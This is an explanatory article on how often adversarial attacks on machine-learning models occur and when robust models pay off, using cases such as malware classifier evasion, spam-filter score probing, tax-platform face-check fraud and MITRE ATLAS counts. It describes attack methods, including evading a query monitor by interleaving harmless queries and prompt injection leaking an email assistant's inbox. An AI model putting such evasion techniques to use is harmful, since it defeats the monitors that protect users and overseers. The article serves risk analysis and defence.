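The effort needed for a first successful attack is also a poor guide to the effort needed for the next one. Skylight and McAfee did nearly all their work before their attacks succeeded, and anyone who knew the text or the position of the tape could then have repeated them with almost no effort. A vendor like Cylance may therefore see no attacks for years and then thousands in a week. An attacker of Cloud Vision, by contrast, has to repeat the work for every new picture.

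Eykholt and colleagues looked for a common pattern in four cases from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. Two were the Proofpoint and tax cases. The others were a data leak at the face-recognition company Clearview AI and a test in which Kaspersky attacked its own malware detector through a surrogate. In all four, an attacker could query the model, or a copy of it, without limit. A vendor can often prevent this without changing the model.

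Raff, Benaroch and Farris discuss three of the six cases in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025). They consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies for Cylance, because customers hold the product. They see no particular need for one at Proofpoint, since the rest of the filter still worked. For the tax platform, they suggest fingerprints or, preferably, registration in person and a cryptographic key. The key is the more convincing proposal, because criminals using a fingerprint reader on their own phone would again control the sensor.

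### How many attacks are on record

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" matched two reports and "adversarial machine learning" matched six. These searches miss reports that use other words, such as "tricked," to describe an attack on a camera. They also predate ChatGPT, so they don't cover attacks on assistants like Copilot.

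ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE (2021) counted 15 case studies in October 2021, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 33 for September 2025. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, by the training company CyberDefenders, reports 57 for the May 2026 release, as does EC-Council, which certifies security staff. The catalogue therefore gained 18 cases in about four years and then 24 in eight months.

Much of the recent growth may come from better collection of cases. A single project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase contributed more than 20 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). MITRE also began publishing monthly updates.

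Not all of the 57 cases were crimes. The opening example in CyberDefenders, which describes the cases as real attacks on real systems, is a 2020 exercise by Microsoft's red team, employees who play the part of attackers. They copied an internal model that assigned cloud resources and used the copy to get requests wrongly approved. ATLAS also covers poisoning and model theft. Since September 2025, its data has included a grade for the evidence behind each technique, and "feasible" means that the technique has worked in research. The grades help a company rank techniques, but they don't show how many of the cases involved criminals.

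Raff and colleagues took an earlier version of the list, removed cases that lacked independent details or in which people had misled a system entirely by hand, and added some well-known papers that claimed to be practical. Of the eight resulting cases, only the tax fraud was clearly a crime committed by evasion.

### What practitioners say

Companies have seldom treated these attacks as urgent. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, most of the 28 companies in a 2020 survey by Kumar and colleagues did not know how to answer questions about them. Raff and colleagues report that only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. In 2022, Bieringer and colleagues concluded that most of the developers they interviewed did not understand the subject well enough to secure a model in use, although a third felt insecure about it. That year, practitioners generally responded "Why do so?"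 when Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of them about countermeasures.

Researchers have continued to study the gap. A 2023 paper on what keeps companies from adopting defences took its title from the remark "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy". *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) is a user study of both groups.

Some practitioners have considered the threat and decided that others matter more. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that many more common attacks already get past detection, so he saw no reason to prioritise this one. In his view, a criminal business spends less on computing an adversarial example than on building a tool that can produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern.

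In 2020 the consulting firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The few matches in the incident database do not support that forecast.

These surveys measure developers' attention to attacks, not the number of attacks. A developer who has never thought about evasion is unlikely to look for it or report it, so this inattention may partly explain the low counts.

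### Why a short list proves little

A successful evasion is hard to notice. An evaded spam filter delivers the message and logs it as legitimate, as it does with ordinary mail. Even a victim who notices the harm may blame a careless employee, and a company that finds the real cause has little reason to publicise it.

Suppose attackers succeed 1,000 times in a year. Victims notice 5% of these attacks, investigators trace 20% of those to the model's mistake, and 10% of the companies publish what they found. The public record then gains one case, the same as if there had been a single attack and the victim had reported it.

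A lack of reports is better evidence that an attack isn't happening when the attack would leave an object behind, such as tape on a sign, or cause a loss that somebody would investigate, as tax fraud does. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that digital forensics might eventually help investigators tell whether an attacker computed an adversarial example or made a good guess.

### The break-even point

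Nobody knows the true attack rate, but a company can ask how high it would have to be for a more robust model to pay. Raff and colleagues give a simple way to calculate this threshold. Two of their printed equations contain errors (a missing $z$ and a minus sign that should be a plus), but the result follows from their definitions.

Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, and $p$ the share of all inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c$, and an error caused by an attack costs $k$ times as much. If every attack succeeds, the ordinary model's average cost per input is

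$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = c(1-p)(1-A) + kcp.$$

The robust model's accuracy is lower by $z$. It makes this larger number of ordinary mistakes on all inputs, attacked or not, but the attacks themselves have no effect on it:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = c(1-p)(1-A+z) + kcp(1-A+z).$$

The robust model saves $kcp(A-z)$ on attacked inputs and loses $c(1-p)z$ on the rest. The two amounts are equal when

$$z = \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}.$$

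With equal error costs, $k=1$ and the formula reduces to $z = pA$. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the company can give up 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. On 10,000 inputs, the ordinary model makes 495 errors on the 9,900 normal ones and 100 on the attacks, or 595 in total. A robust model that is 94.05% accurate also makes 595.

Unequal costs change the answer. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An honest borrower may return the money, while a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If an error caused by an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the acceptable loss is 0.95/1.99, or about 0.48. The robust model could then get more than half of its inputs wrong and still break even.

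The next table gives the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for an ordinary model that is 95% accurate.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attacked error costs 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 9.5 | 50.0 | 87.2 |

In the upper rows, the result depends almost entirely on the product $kp$, so a rare attack that does great damage justifies about the same sacrifice as a common one that does little. Raff and colleagues also write that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their model implies the reverse, because $z$ grows with $A$.

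### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats training as free. If the robust model costs an extra $D$ and handles $N$ inputs before the company replaces it, it pays only if

$$Nc\,\big[kp(A-z)-(1-p)z\big] > D.$$

If each error costs $1, the attack rate is 1% and the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy, the robust model saves $0.0045 per input. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. If the ordinary model cost $10,000 to train, a hundredfold increase would add $990,000, which would take 220 million inputs to recover. The ten-step adversarial training from the previous section takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training, so it would add $80,000, which would take about 18 million inputs to recover. If $z$ makes the expression in brackets negative, no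 number of inputs will recover the added cost.

The assumption that the robust model stops every attack is also generous. Let $s$ be the share of attacks that succeed against the ordinary model and $r$ the share that succeed against the robust one. The break-even point is then

$$z = \frac{kp}{1-p}\,(s-r),$$

where $z$ now counts only the accuracy lost on normal inputs. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gives up 5.9 points compared with the best ordinary model and still mislabels 24.7% of attacked pictures. If every attack works on the ordinary model and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model pays once an attacked error costs about eight times as much as a normal one. With one attack in 10,000 inputs, the ratio has to be nearly 800.

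Repeated attempts make robustness less valuable. An attacker who can try five different pictures and needs only one to work would succeed against that model about 76% of the time if the attempts were independent. If the five attempts are counted as one attack, the required cost ratio at a 1% attack rate rises from 8 to 24.

The value of $p$ also changes over time. It may jump when somebody publishes an attack method and fall when attackers give up on a product. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies check random samples of their model's predictions, which puts an upper limit on $p$. For example, if careful inspection of 3,000 random inputs finds no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. This only works if the inspectors can recognise an attack, and the limit applies only to the period sampled.

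*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) replaces the single attack rate with a risk score for each kind of attack. The product's owner answers questions about how the system operates, what a particular attacker could do and how serious the consequences would be. Software then combines the answers with success rates from published experiments. *FRAME* reports that the results agreed well with experts' judgements in tests on six real applications. However, published success rates can mislead, as they did for the patches on stop signs.

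### How strong an attacker to plan for

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. They argue that an attacker who knows everything about a model has usually broken into the company already and has easier ways to do harm. For instance, someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans could alter the patient's record instead. Attacks are much less reliable when the attacker's knowledge is imperfect. In tests that Raff and colleagues cite, at most 33% succeeded, compared with 100% under full knowledge.

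They make exceptions for governments, banks and successful suppliers whose models go into other companies' products. They also expect that as a company closes its ordinary security holes, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option left, so they want every company to include robustness in its long-term plans.

In their grid of risks, Raff and colleagues class evasion with full knowledge of the model as "impractical", but Cylance delivered its model to every customer, as they acknowledge when they discuss that case. The label therefore fits a model on a guarded server much better than one on the attacker's own computer.

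Gilmer and colleagues criticised small pixel budgets as unrealistic in 2018. Apruzzese and colleagues also want more realistic attackers but point out that the earlier paper dealt mainly with images and with research from before 2018. They add that a company should first estimate what an attacker would spend and gain, which determines how likely the attack is. It should then simulate the attack to measure the damage, and pay for a defence only if it costs much less than the harm it prevents. Of the 88 research papers they reviewed, 27% never mention costs, and those that do often leave out human labour.

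Athalye and colleagues set out an opposing rule after breaking a series of defences, and Eykholt and colleagues quote it to dispute it: "It is not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". The best argument for the rule is the record of defences that looked good until somebody attacked them properly, including most of the twelve that Nasr and colleagues tested on language models. A defence that works only against today's lazy attackers may also fail during the product's lifetime, which for a car can be 15 years.

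Much of this disagreement comes from confusing whether a defence works with whether a company should buy it. Researchers testing whether a defence works should use the strongest attack they can devise, and Apruzzese and colleagues accept this. A company deciding whether to buy the defence also needs to know how likely the attack is.

Eykholt and colleagues show that a robust model can be useful without being perfect. They attacked an ordinary model and a robust, adversarially trained one while a monitor looked for series of similar queries. A standard gradient attack succeeded undetected in 41 of 100 trials against the ordinary model but in only seven against the robust one, because it needed more queries against the robust model, which gave the monitor more chances to detect it. But robust training also lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 93.1% to 82.6%. When the attacker sent 35 rounds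 of harmless queries between attack rounds, successes against the robust model rose from seven to 25, and the researchers say that longer gaps let nearly every attack through.

### Cheaper attacks

Raff and colleagues ask in their introduction how dangerous attacks would become "if vulnerability discovery is automated using ML", but their estimates of $p$ do not account for this. Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that automation is making attacks cheaper. Avery's malware-writing model cost at most $1,600 to train. OpenAI automated the search for attacks on language models, as did Nasr and colleagues. Expert labour was the main cost in the phishing contest, so a tool that replaces even part of it could save attackers more than cheaper queries would.

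If this raised the attack rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and an error caused by an attack cost 100 times as much as a normal one, the most accuracy a company should give up for a robust model would rise from 0.94 to 47.7 percentage points. A company that was right to reject a robust model at the lower attack rate could then be better off with one.

But the same tools also help criminals write convincing phishing messages and find ordinary software bugs. Attackers choose the easiest route, so attacks on models will become more common mainly if they get easier more quickly than the alternatives do, or if defenders block the alternatives first. Avery's result fits either view, because his model wrote new malware instead of altering old files to exploit a known weakness in the classifier.

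### Which of the six products would gain

A more robust face matcher would not have helped the Shanghai tax platform, because the videos showed the right faces. In the formula, $s$ equals $r$ and the acceptable loss is zero. At Proofpoint, hiding the scores was a better first step because, according to the company, it did not make the filter less effective. For Cloud Vision, a wrong label on a holiday photograph does about the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it. A website that uses such a service to block violent uploads has more reason to use a more robust model, because it faces more attacks and each successful one does more damage.

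Cars are harder to judge. A misread speed limit can cause a crash, but the danger is much the same whether tape or mud caused the misreading, so $k$ may be close to one unless an attacker picks the most dangerous sign. Because so few attacks are known, a more robust model that misread ordinary signs even slightly more often would probably cause more accidents than it prevented.

Of the six cases, antivirus software has the strongest reason to use a more robust model. The original MalConv missed 2.8% of ordinary malware but about 95% of padded malware. The monotone version missed 11.2% of ordinary malware. On these figures, the monotone version misses less malware overall once roughly 9% of malicious files contain such padding. Attackers could reach that share quickly by sharing a padding text like Skylight's. A vendor can also run both kinds of model together, as Microsoft does.

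A leaked inbox does far more harm than a poor summary, so training that reduces successful prompt injections against an email assistant can be worthwhile even if attacks are rare. When the assistant faces hundreds of malicious emails, blocking outgoing data helps more than this training and doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.
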